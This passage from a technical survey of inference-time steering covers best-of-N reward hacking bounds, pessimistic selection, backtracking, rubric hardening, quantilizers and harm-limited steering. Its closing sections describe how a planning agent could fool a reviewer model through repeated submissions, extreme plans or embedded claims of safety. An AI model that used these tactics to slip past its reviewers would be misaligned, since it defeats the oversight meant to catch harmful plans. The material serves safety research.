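$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(s(y) - r(y))^2\big]$$

In the example, 1% of answers have an error of 1, so $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

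This average gives little weight to answers that the frozen model rarely writes, while a steered policy may return them often. The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy $\pi$ shifts probability toward such answers:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

A policy that returns only the good answers in the example makes each of them 16 times as likely as before, so its coefficient is 16. A high coefficient means poor coverage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the steered policy is at most

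$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[|s(y) - r(y)|\big] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\, \varepsilon^2}$$

A policy that returned only overrated answers would have a coefficient of 100, which gives a limit of 1. Its actual error is also 1, so the limit can't be any lower in general.

Huang and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. For any program and any coefficient $C$ of at least 16 that the frozen model allows, there is a combination of true reward and score for which the program's average true reward falls short of that of a policy with coefficient at most $C$ by at least

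$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\, \varepsilon^2}$$

With $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, the shortfall is 0.1. More computation can't remove it, because the program can't distinguish an excellent answer with an unusually high score from an overrated one.

Best-of-N can do worse than this. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\, \varepsilon^2}$$

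The first term accounts for the risk that the candidates include no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second accounts for errors in the score. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and substituting N into the Cauchy–Schwarz limit gives the second term. The two terms balance at roughly $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ candidates. In the example this is 29, close to the true peak of 24, but the agreement is partly luck because the estimate leaves out the constants.

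Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow with $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. Even with the best N, the guaranteed upper limit on best-of-N's shortfall shrinks with the cube root of $C\varepsilon^2$ instead of its square root. To cut that limit to a tenth, a developer would have to reduce the mean squared error 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold. The best N also differs between prompts, and developers usually don't know what it is.

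These results are less discouraging for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. A policy that draws only from the right answers, in their original proportions, raises the probability of each by the same factor. In that case, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee.

### Selecting more cautiously

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL penalty of the usual objective with the chi-squared divergence, which equals $\frac{1}{2}(C(\pi) - 1)$. The penalty therefore applies directly to the coefficient that limits the error. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each frozen probability by the weight

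$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how cautious the program is, and $c$ is a cutoff. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, while the usual factor $e^{\lambda s}$ rises exponentially. The program works as follows:

1. The frozen model writes N answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program finds the cutoff $c$ at which the average weight of these answers is 1.
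3. It goes through a second set of N answers and accepts each with probability $w(y)/w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the weight of the highest possible score.
4. It returns the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more answer from the frozen model.

According to the theory, $\beta$ should be about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, which is 0.025 in the example. With many candidates, the cutoff is then 0.68, so ordinary answers get no weight. The program returns a good answer 79% of the time and an overrated one 21% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for best-of-24. Drawing more candidates only brings the program's results closer to these figures, whereas best-of-N would eventually return only overrated answers.

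InferenceTimePessimism would also return only overrated answers if $\beta$ were set too low, for example at 0.002. Its advantage is that a developer can choose the caution and the amount of computation separately, while in best-of-N both depend on N. With scores from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, its straight-line weights also take only on the order of ten draws, apart from logarithmic factors, while accepting and rejecting answers according to $e^{\lambda s}$ at the equivalent $\lambda = 10$ could take on the order of 22,000.

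In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues had Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini answer school math problems from GSM8K and used four reward models to score the answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer. Each figure is uncertain by about one point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
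| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N first improved accuracy and then lowered it as N grew. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but gained almost nothing over a single answer. With the two strongest reward models, the two methods performed about equally well. InferenceTimePessimism was usually more accurate on harder math and exam questions, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

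The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each test but kept N at 8,192. All the tasks had right or wrong answers, and their theory predicts that, for such tasks, a well-chosen N does nearly as well. They did not test the predicted advantage for graded answers, such as proofs or advice.

Other researchers make the score itself more conservative. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes answers whose reward estimate is uncertain. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adjusts the weights of several reward models and reports less reward hacking on math and on questions about images. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends limiting the score's influence on selection, but adds that this does not fix an unreliable score.

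### Counting wins instead of reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N because they measure success by win rate. This is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the frozen model, with a tie counting as half a win. They argue that win rate fits practice better because reward models learn from comparisons and nobody observes a numerical true reward. Doubling every score also changes the mean squared error, even though best-of-N would still choose the same answers.

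They measure the score's quality by the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which is how often the score and the true reward rank two frozen answers differently. In the example, this happens when exactly one of the two answers is overrated, so $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} = 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 2%.

To measure coverage, they use

$$E_M(\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - M\right)\right]$$

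where $\pi^*$ is now any policy chosen for comparison. This is the share of $\pi^*$'s probability that a program cannot match if it makes no answer more than $M$ times as likely as before. For the policy that returns only good answers in the example, it is 0.5 at $M = 8$ and zero from $M = 16$ upward.

Apart from logarithmic factors, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N falls short of the win rate of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

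$$N\, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + E_N(\pi^*)$$

They also prove that, in the worst case, no program that samples and scores answers can do much better than best-of-N with the right N. If N is too large, though, the result can still get worse.

The two papers are compatible. Huang and colleagues' difficult cases involve rare answers whose true reward is very different from their score. Such answers can change the average reward greatly but hardly affect the win rate, where a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. The win rate is therefore a reasonable measure for tone or general helpfulness, but a poor one for rare and severe harm. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good average reward.

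They also propose a simple variant of best-of-N that more candidates cannot harm. The program draws N answers, ranks them by score, keeps the top $N/M$ and returns one of those at random. Its shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

$$E_M(\pi^*) + M\, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

With $M$ fixed, a larger $N$ only shrinks the last term. In the example with $M = 16$ and many candidates, the top sixteenth consists of all the overrated answers (1% of all candidates) and most of the good ones (5.25% of all candidates). The program returns an overrated answer 16% of the time, and the average true reward is 0.87.

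Sriraman and Block say that the variant "provably eliminates reward-hacking", by which they mean that performance no longer declines as N grows. Overrated answers remain in the selection, and in the example they would make up all of it if $M = 100$. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at high N is not a concern.

### Small errors over many tokens

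Token-level steering uses the score hundreds of times in one answer, so even small errors can add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c, and the value of a prefix is the probability that the finished answer will contain none. The program multiplies the frozen model's probability for each letter by the value of the prefix that ends with that letter.

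With exact values, the program chooses a and b equally often and never writes c. If the value function overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%, the program chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. The factor of 1.1 compounds with each letter, so after 100 letters, an answer made up only of a's is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times as likely as one made up only of b's, although the two should be equally likely.

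The overall mix of answers changes more slowly than that. In 100 letters, the program writes about 52 a's instead of 50, which is within normal variation. In 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,238 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many, so almost every answer is recognizably biased. All these answers still earn the full reward, so the error here reduces variety without lowering quality.

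An error can also cancel the steering altogether. In Rohatgi and colleagues' second example, the model writes zeros and ones, and the reward is the share of ones. With correct values, each digit should be a one 73% of the time. If the value function lags by one digit, its values are never off by more than a factor of two. But all candidates for the next digit then get the same value, so the program writes ones only 50% of the time.

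These problems don't arise if the value function is exactly right for a different reward that is close to the intended one. The log ratio of two language models has this property. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why such ratios seem to steer single tokens better than value functions trained by regression.

For other value functions, they propose a method called VGB, which can erase tokens. At each step it adds a token or removes the last one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

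- adding token $z$: $\pi_0(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, \hat V(x, y_{\le t}, z)$
- erasing the last token: $\hat V(x, y_{\le t})$

Here $\hat V$ is the estimated value, on the exponential scale if the target uses $e^{\lambda r}$. With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to the value of the current prefix, so the program adds and erases equally often. If the value function overestimates the value of prefixes ending in "a" by 10%, the program is too likely to add an "a", but it then erases it with probability 51% instead of 50%. In the long run the two effects cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the finished answers follow the target distribution as closely as desired, provided that every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and the program has access to the exact reward of finished answers.

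The second condition limits what backtracking can do. Backtracking corrects errors in the scores of prefixes, but if the reward model overrates a finished answer, the target overrates it too.

Backtracking is also slow. The number of steps grows at least with the square of the answer's length, so a 500-token answer takes about 250,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. Working in blocks of 25 tokens reduces this to about 400, but each step then has to sample whole blocks. If the value function is accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker, but the program still gives most of the target's typical answers a reasonable probability, and best-of-N can then choose among them.

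The experiments were small. In the letter task with trained value functions, VGB stayed closer to the target than ordinary token-level steering, and its advantage grew with length. In a second test, a small model had to complete bracket sequences unlike those in its training data, and no setting of two blockwise methods was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. In a third, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct spread of lengths better (an error of 70 versus 92), but otherwise the two methods were about equal. In practice, the program stopped as soon as it completed an answer, which saves time, but the proof doesn't cover stopping this way.

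### Gaps in a rubric

Errors in a rubric's score often come from what the criteria leave out. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the question. In one, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, and it got full marks because the rubric checked only the name of the capital. In the other, a criterion asked for a definition of convergence without stating what the definition should contain, so a wrong definition passed.

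If no criterion checks for a flaw, the flawed answer only ties with a correct one, as with the answer that puts Paris in Asia. Best-of-N is more likely to select the flawed answer when the flaw makes other criteria easier to pass. For example, a long list of guesses is more likely to include the required facts.

Yang and colleagues' method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before anyone uses the rubric. Each round has two steps:

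1. **Attack.** A language model writes an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious defect. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect exists and matters.
2. **Repair.** Another model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact.

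The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. Rubricon also writes deliberately bad answers, but as one step among several.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. With RubricArmor's rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini chose the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics written in one pass. The number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on JudgeBench, so the improvement came from better criteria.

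The gain depended on the attacker writing out deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and was 72.8% when it wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The gain also depended on the model that wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

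Yang and colleagues also retrained three small Qwen models with the rubrics and got the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that correct for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since padding and heavy formatting are common ways to exploit a rubric. They did not test the rubrics for steering a frozen model. The attacker finds only defects that it generates and the quality judge recognizes, and best-of-N with many candidates may produce others.

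### Limiting harm by staying near the frozen model

Quantilizers, an idea from AI safety research, are designed to limit the harm from errors in the score that nobody has found. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed them in a paper presented in 2016, as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top share $q$, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-N approximates this rule, with $q = 1/M$.

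Choosing from the top share makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any harm $h(y)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_q}[h(y)] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\, h(y) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, h(y)$$

The expected harm of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is or how the score misjudges it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, quantilizers are also the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

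Best-of-N has a matching guarantee. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's probability under the frozen model. Its expected harm is therefore at most N times the frozen model's, so best-of-10 has the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer.

| Harmful answers from the frozen model | Limit for best-of-16 | Limit for best-of-1,000 |
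|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | no limit |

The guarantee is reassuring only when the frozen model's harm rate and N are both low. If the score favors harmful answers, the real rate can come close to the limit. In the example at the start of this section, overrated answers make up 1% of the frozen model's output, but best-of-16 returns them 15% of the time. Even with a harm rate of one in a million, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day produces 100 harmful answers a day, and best-of-16 could raise that to 1,600.

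Blockwise selection has a much weaker guarantee, because the factors for the blocks multiply. With eight candidates for each of 20 blocks, an answer can become up to $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, times as likely as before.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds for the true reward as well as for harm. If the score never underrates an action and overrates actions from the trusted distribution by $k$ on average, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its average score minus $k/q$. In the running example, $k$ is 0.01 and the top sixteenth has an average score of 1.03, so the guaranteed true reward is $1.03 - 0.16 = 0.87$, which is what the program achieves. There is no such guarantee if the score can also underrate actions without limit, because large hidden benefits in some actions could offset large hidden harms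 in others, and the average would look harmless.

Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated games with faulty scores, such as one that rewarded leaning forward instead of hopping forward. In all three games, the quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximize the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

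*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic objection that somebody has to supply the trusted distribution and choose an acceptable risk. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. For a language model, the frozen policy serves as the trusted distribution, but it was trained on text people wrote for many purposes, some harmful. Its harm rate is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would have to check about three million answers and find no harmful ones.

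## Combining several goals and choosing an agent's actions

People usually want more than one quality in an answer, such as helpfulness and caution, or detail and brevity. A developer can build a separate score for each quality and add the scores with weights at the time of use:

$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)$$

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked sink. Best-of-3 produces three answers, and two scorers rate them for helpfulness and caution. The last three columns give the weighted sums, with the weight for helpfulness first.

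| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Weights 0.8, 0.2 | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour in a strong chemical cleaner | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.78** | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Use a plunger, then clean the trap | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | **0.75** | 0.79 |
| Call a plumber | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.60 | **0.92** |

The chemical cleaner wins if helpfulness has more than about 71% of the weight, and the plumber wins if helpfulness has less than about 29%. Changing the weights doesn't require training or scoring the answers again.

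Some answers can't get the highest combined score with any weights. If the plunger answer had scored 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for caution, then for every choice of weights one of the two extreme answers would have scored higher, even though the plunger answer is the most balanced of the three.

Weighted sums also work for unfinished answers if the value functions estimate average rewards, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Soft values don't add up this way. Suppose a prefix is equally likely to lead to an answer that earns 1 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, or to one with those rewards reversed. The total reward is always 1, so its soft value is also 1. But with $\lambda = 2$, each reward has a soft value of 0.72, and the two add up to 1.43. The sum is too high because steering can favor either answer, but not both at once.

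When Mudgal and colleagues steered block by block for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answers also became longer. To correct this, they used a weighted sum that included their length score with a negative weight. This kept the length about the same as without steering, but the answers then won fewer comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. If the judge favored long answers, some of the lost wins may not reflect a loss of quality. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can offer similar flexibility through "reward soups", which average the parameters of models trained on different rewards.

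### A limit on harm instead of a weight

A weight for caution doesn't tell the developer how much harm to expect. Safe RLHF, a retraining method from 2023, sets a limit instead. It uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm, and looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost is at most $\tau$. Chittepu and colleagues apply the same idea to a frozen model and call their method Lagrangian reward augmentation, or LARA. They maximize the objective $J$ from the first section, with the limit added:

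$$\max_\pi\, J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \tau$$

If some policy can stay below the limit with room to spare, the solution is to steer with the score $r - \mu c$ for the right number $\mu \ge 0$. This number acts as a price for harm. To find it, the program minimizes

$$g(\mu) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda (r - \mu c)}\big]\Big] + \mu\tau$$

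where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. The slope of $g$ is $\tau$ minus the average cost of the steered answers, so at the minimum the average cost equals the limit, unless it is already below the limit at $\mu = 0$. A higher $\mu$ never raises the average cost, which means that the program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval.

For example, suppose the frozen model gives two answers with equal probability. The risky answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe answer has 0 for both. With $\lambda = 2$ and no penalty on harm ($\mu = 0$), steering returns the risky answer 88% of the time, so the average cost is 0.88. If the limit on the average cost is 0.25, the program might try $\mu = 1$ (0.50, too high), then $\mu = 2$ (0.12, lower than necessary), then $\mu = 1.5$ (0.27, slightly too high), and settle at about 1.55.

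Chittepu and colleagues calibrated $\mu$ on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of answers that people have rated separately for helpfulness and harm. The frozen model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, generated 20 answers to each prompt. To allow for differences between these prompts and those in actual use, they repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data and took a value near the top of the range. This took about two minutes. The table shows the results of best-of-20 with the calibrated score.

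| Limit on average cost | Calibrated μ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

Every feasible limit held. $\mu$ rises steeply near −4.50 because the frozen model doesn't write answers safe enough to go much below that value, however heavily harm is penalized.

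The limit is hard to interpret, however. The cost model learned from pairs of answers, which determine only differences in cost, so a limit of −4 does not correspond to a particular rate of harmful answers. A developer has to choose the limit by looking at the costs the frozen model already achieves. The limit also applies to the average, so a model can meet it while giving a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. For token-level steering, the calibrated $\mu$ is only a heuristic.

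Chittepu and colleagues then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using separate reward and cost models as evaluators. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness overall, and best-of-20 with the calibrated score had the best balance among the steering methods. Best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO, a retraining method, and about as harmless. The token-level methods were less helpful than the unsteered model.

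When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing $\mu$ made almost no difference to the best-of-20 results. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the calibrated trade-off still comes mostly from evaluators built much like the scorers.

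### Pooling several models

A developer may have several scorers of unknown quality. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, combines reward models and language models in one formula:

$$\pi(y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(y)\Big)$$

The score $s_i$ is the reward if the scorer is a reward model, and the log probability of the answer if it is a language model. The weights $\omega_i$ need not add up to 1 and can be negative, which makes a scorer that is usually wrong useful. In practice, one model generates the candidates. The program subtracts that model's log probability from each candidate's weighted score, because the sampling already accounts for it, and then draws one candidate according to the resulting scores.

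The weights come from a small calibration set with known answers. In one experiment, researchers paired a vision-language model, which answered 63.4% of science questions correctly, with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, its best weight was negative. The combination then did better than the model alone, but real reward models are seldom wrong so consistently.

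In a second experiment, four small language models scored answers to school math problems. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the answers, the fitted weights were 33.9 for Phi-3.5-mini, 10.2 for Qwen3-0.6B, 2.6 for Qwen2-1.5B and about zero for Gemma. The pool usually did better than best-of-N with any single model's score or with a plain sum of the scores. But most of the weight is on Phi-3.5-mini, which solves 81.5% of the problems by itself, while Gemma solves 43.7%. A developer who could run Phi-3.5-mini would probably have it write the answers, and in that case all the methods gave only slight improvements.

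### Matching one person's preferences

Weighted sums always favor more of each quality with a positive weight. A person may instead want a moderate amount, such as an answer of medium complexity. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, let the user state a target between 0 and 1 for each attribute. A language model scores every candidate answer on each attribute, and the program picks the answer closest to the target:

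$$y^* = \arg\min_y \sqrt{\sum_i \big(s_i(y) - t_i\big)^2}$$

In the sink example, a target of 0.5 for both qualities would select the balanced answer that no weights could.

To improve the scores, the prompt includes five similar questions with their correct scores. The model considers all the answers together and explains its reasoning before scoring them. Adams and colleagues tested this on moral questions with six attributes, such as care, loyalty and authority, and on general requests with five, such as correctness and verbosity. They counted a choice as correct if that answer was also closest to the target according to human ratings. The general requests have two answers each, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

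| Test and model | Target described in the prompt | Closest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| General requests, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| General requests, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Scoring and matching did better than describing the target in the prompt, but most of these results were not far above chance. Some targets are profiles that few people would want, such as low correctness, which makes the test harder because language models tend to choose answers that rate highly on everything.

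The method is slower than prompting because it needs a separate prompt for each attribute, but the program can store the scores and reuse them for other users. Seven levels for each of six moral attributes give 117,649 possible targets, and the same set of scores works for all of them. All attributes count equally, and Adams and colleagues suggest adding weights in future work.

### Steering actions in text games

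The same approach works when a program chooses actions instead of words. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2026), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues steer agents that play text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 games. Each scene offers a list of actions, with labels for game points and for harms such as killing, deception and stealing. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive.

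For each of ten test games, Mujtaba and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning to collect points, then froze it. They also trained classifiers on other games to predict whether an action involves a given harm. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average. During play, the program mixes the two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\, P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

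At $\alpha = 0$, the agent plays as before, and at $\alpha = 1$, the classifier alone determines its actions. The table gives points as a percentage of the maximum. The other columns are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100, and lower scores are better.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking | Harm to others' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
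| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering produces more ethical behavior than training with a penalty. The violation counts support this, but steering also loses many more points. Steering at $\alpha = 0.5$ lowered violations by 62 and lost 14 of the agent's 30 points, while training with a penalty lowered violations by 56 and lost only two points. At $\alpha = 1$, the steered agent earned no more points than random play.

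The mixing formula may explain much of this loss. Suppose an agent has two actions and gives the one that earns more points a probability of 0.90. The table compares mixing at $\alpha = 0.5$ with multiplying the two probabilities and rescaling, as most of the steering methods for text do.

| Situation | Agent | Classifier | Mixed | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action is harmful | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
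| Both actions are harmless | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

When both actions are harmless, the classifier scores them equally, so mixing makes half the agent's choices random. Multiplying doesn't change the agent's choices in this case, and when one action is harmful, it suppresses that action more than mixing does.

Steering did have a practical advantage, because its classifiers worked on games they had not seen in training, while an agent trained with a penalty needs several hours of training for each game. Steering can also target a single harm. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered against killing alone, killings fell to half the random agent's level. Killing and physical harm tended to fall together, but deception tended to rise when they fell, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games.

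Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the agents trained with a penalty toward harm. Deception and killing rose almost to the levels of the agents trained only for points. Anyone who controls the steering score can therefore undo much of the safety gained in training.

### Reviewing an agent's plans

The games list every possible action, but an agent built on a language model writes its own plans and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Some alignment researchers propose that a separate instance of a language model review each plan first. The steps are roughly:

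1. The agent submits a plan before it uses a tool or changes its stored goals.
2. A new instance reads the plan and the agent's goals, and answers questions such as how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect could be.
3. Further instances estimate how likely each side effect is, and the program averages their estimates.
4. If the risk is low, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it revises the plan or asks a person.

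The averaged estimate is a value function in the loose sense. The reviewer has to be a new instance that has not read the agent's reasoning, because an agent that has reasoned its way to a bad plan will probably approve it when asked again. The reviews may add only a modest amount of work, because developers already want to check whether a plan will succeed, and the program can save the longest reviews for the riskiest plans.

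Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers independently misses 10% of harmful plans, all three miss the same plan only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, together they may miss nearly 10%. Using models from different developers would probably help.

Proponents also argue that aligning a separate steering part is easier than aligning a whole system. A large model's behavior depends on billions of weights and on tendencies learned over many stages of training, while a reviewer's instructions can be a page of plain language that people can read and correct. The game experiments offer some support, since small classifiers changed how agents behaved without retraining them. But a reviewer can only reject plans, so the planner still has to propose a good one. Adding explicit goals and a planner to a language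 model also makes it more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous.

### Objections to relying on a reviewer

One objection is that a language model learns to predict text, so its account of human values may reflect what people commonly write about values rather than what they care about. The model's own actions may also differ from that account. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that the actions models choose often diverge from the values they state, by amounts that vary with the model and the situation. It warns against predicting a model's behavior from its stated values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) notes that earlier studies relied mainly on questionnaires, and introduces a large set of scenarios, based on ten basic human values, in which a model must choose an action.

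This gap is partly an argument for plan review. If a model judges better than it acts, having one instance judge another's plans uses the better ability. But the reviewer's verdict is still only a statement, and it may be wrong about what people want.

In the LessWrong discussion *fragility of value vs llms*, one participant replies that a language model's picture of human values only has to be a passable first guess. It must be good enough to prevent disaster while the system learns more, and it must include the knowledge that people want honesty, fairness and a willingness to shut down, and that no description of their values is complete. This assumes that the system keeps learning, whereas a frozen reviewer improves only when people revise its instructions or replace the model.

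The same reply concedes that such a picture of values is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to produce a wrong judgment. One objection is therefore that strong optimization would exploit the reviewer. Two sets of values that agree on ordinary plans can disagree sharply on extreme ones, which a capable planner searches for. Even repeated submissions can exploit the reviewer, because they find its rare mistakes just as best-of-N finds overrated answers. A plan can also contain text that influences the reviewer, such as a claim that the plan is entirely safe.

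Proponents reply that a frozen planner receives no training that rewards it for deceiving the reviewer. This removes one source of deceptive plans, but repeated attempts can still select for plans that the reviewer wrongly approves. Limiting resubmissions would reduce this effect. Developers may also loosen the reviewer, because rejecting many plans makes the product slower and less useful.

Another reply is to give the agent a less ambitious goal. An agent told to follow instructions, check its understanding and accept correction doesn't need a complete theory of human values, and people can stop it when the reviewer makes a mistake. Proponents also want people to read the agent's recorded reasoning, with other models helping to search it, but this record may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. A reviewer that examines a plan's likely consequences relies less on this record,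 but can still be misled if the plan leaves out what the agent will do.

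## Retraining and steering compared

Retraining and steering approximate the same target policy, so a fair test would measure which comes closer to it with the same data and computation. None of the experiments below holds everything equal. Some compare the methods at the same KL divergence or with the same number of candidates. Others compare a steered base model with a released chat model that had far more training.

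### At equal distance from the frozen model

In 2024, Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding with three ways of retraining: PPO, DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with extra regularization. The frozen model was the smallest PaLM 2, and the scorer was the same size. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained DPO and IPO on new pairs of the model's own answers. They varied the penalty in training and the strength of steering, then compared results at equal KL divergence from the frozen model.

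When the goal was longer answers, token-level steering did better than all three retraining methods at the same divergence, and blockwise selection did better than token-level steering. When the goal was helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model, blockwise selection clearly beat PPO and IPO. It also beat IPO on summaries, but best-of-N beat both.

The choice of measure favored retraining. PPO, DPO and IPO directly optimize reward against the divergence of whole answers, while the token-level method optimizes a different objective. For best-of-N and blockwise selection, the comparison also used an upper bound on the divergence, which can be higher than the true value.

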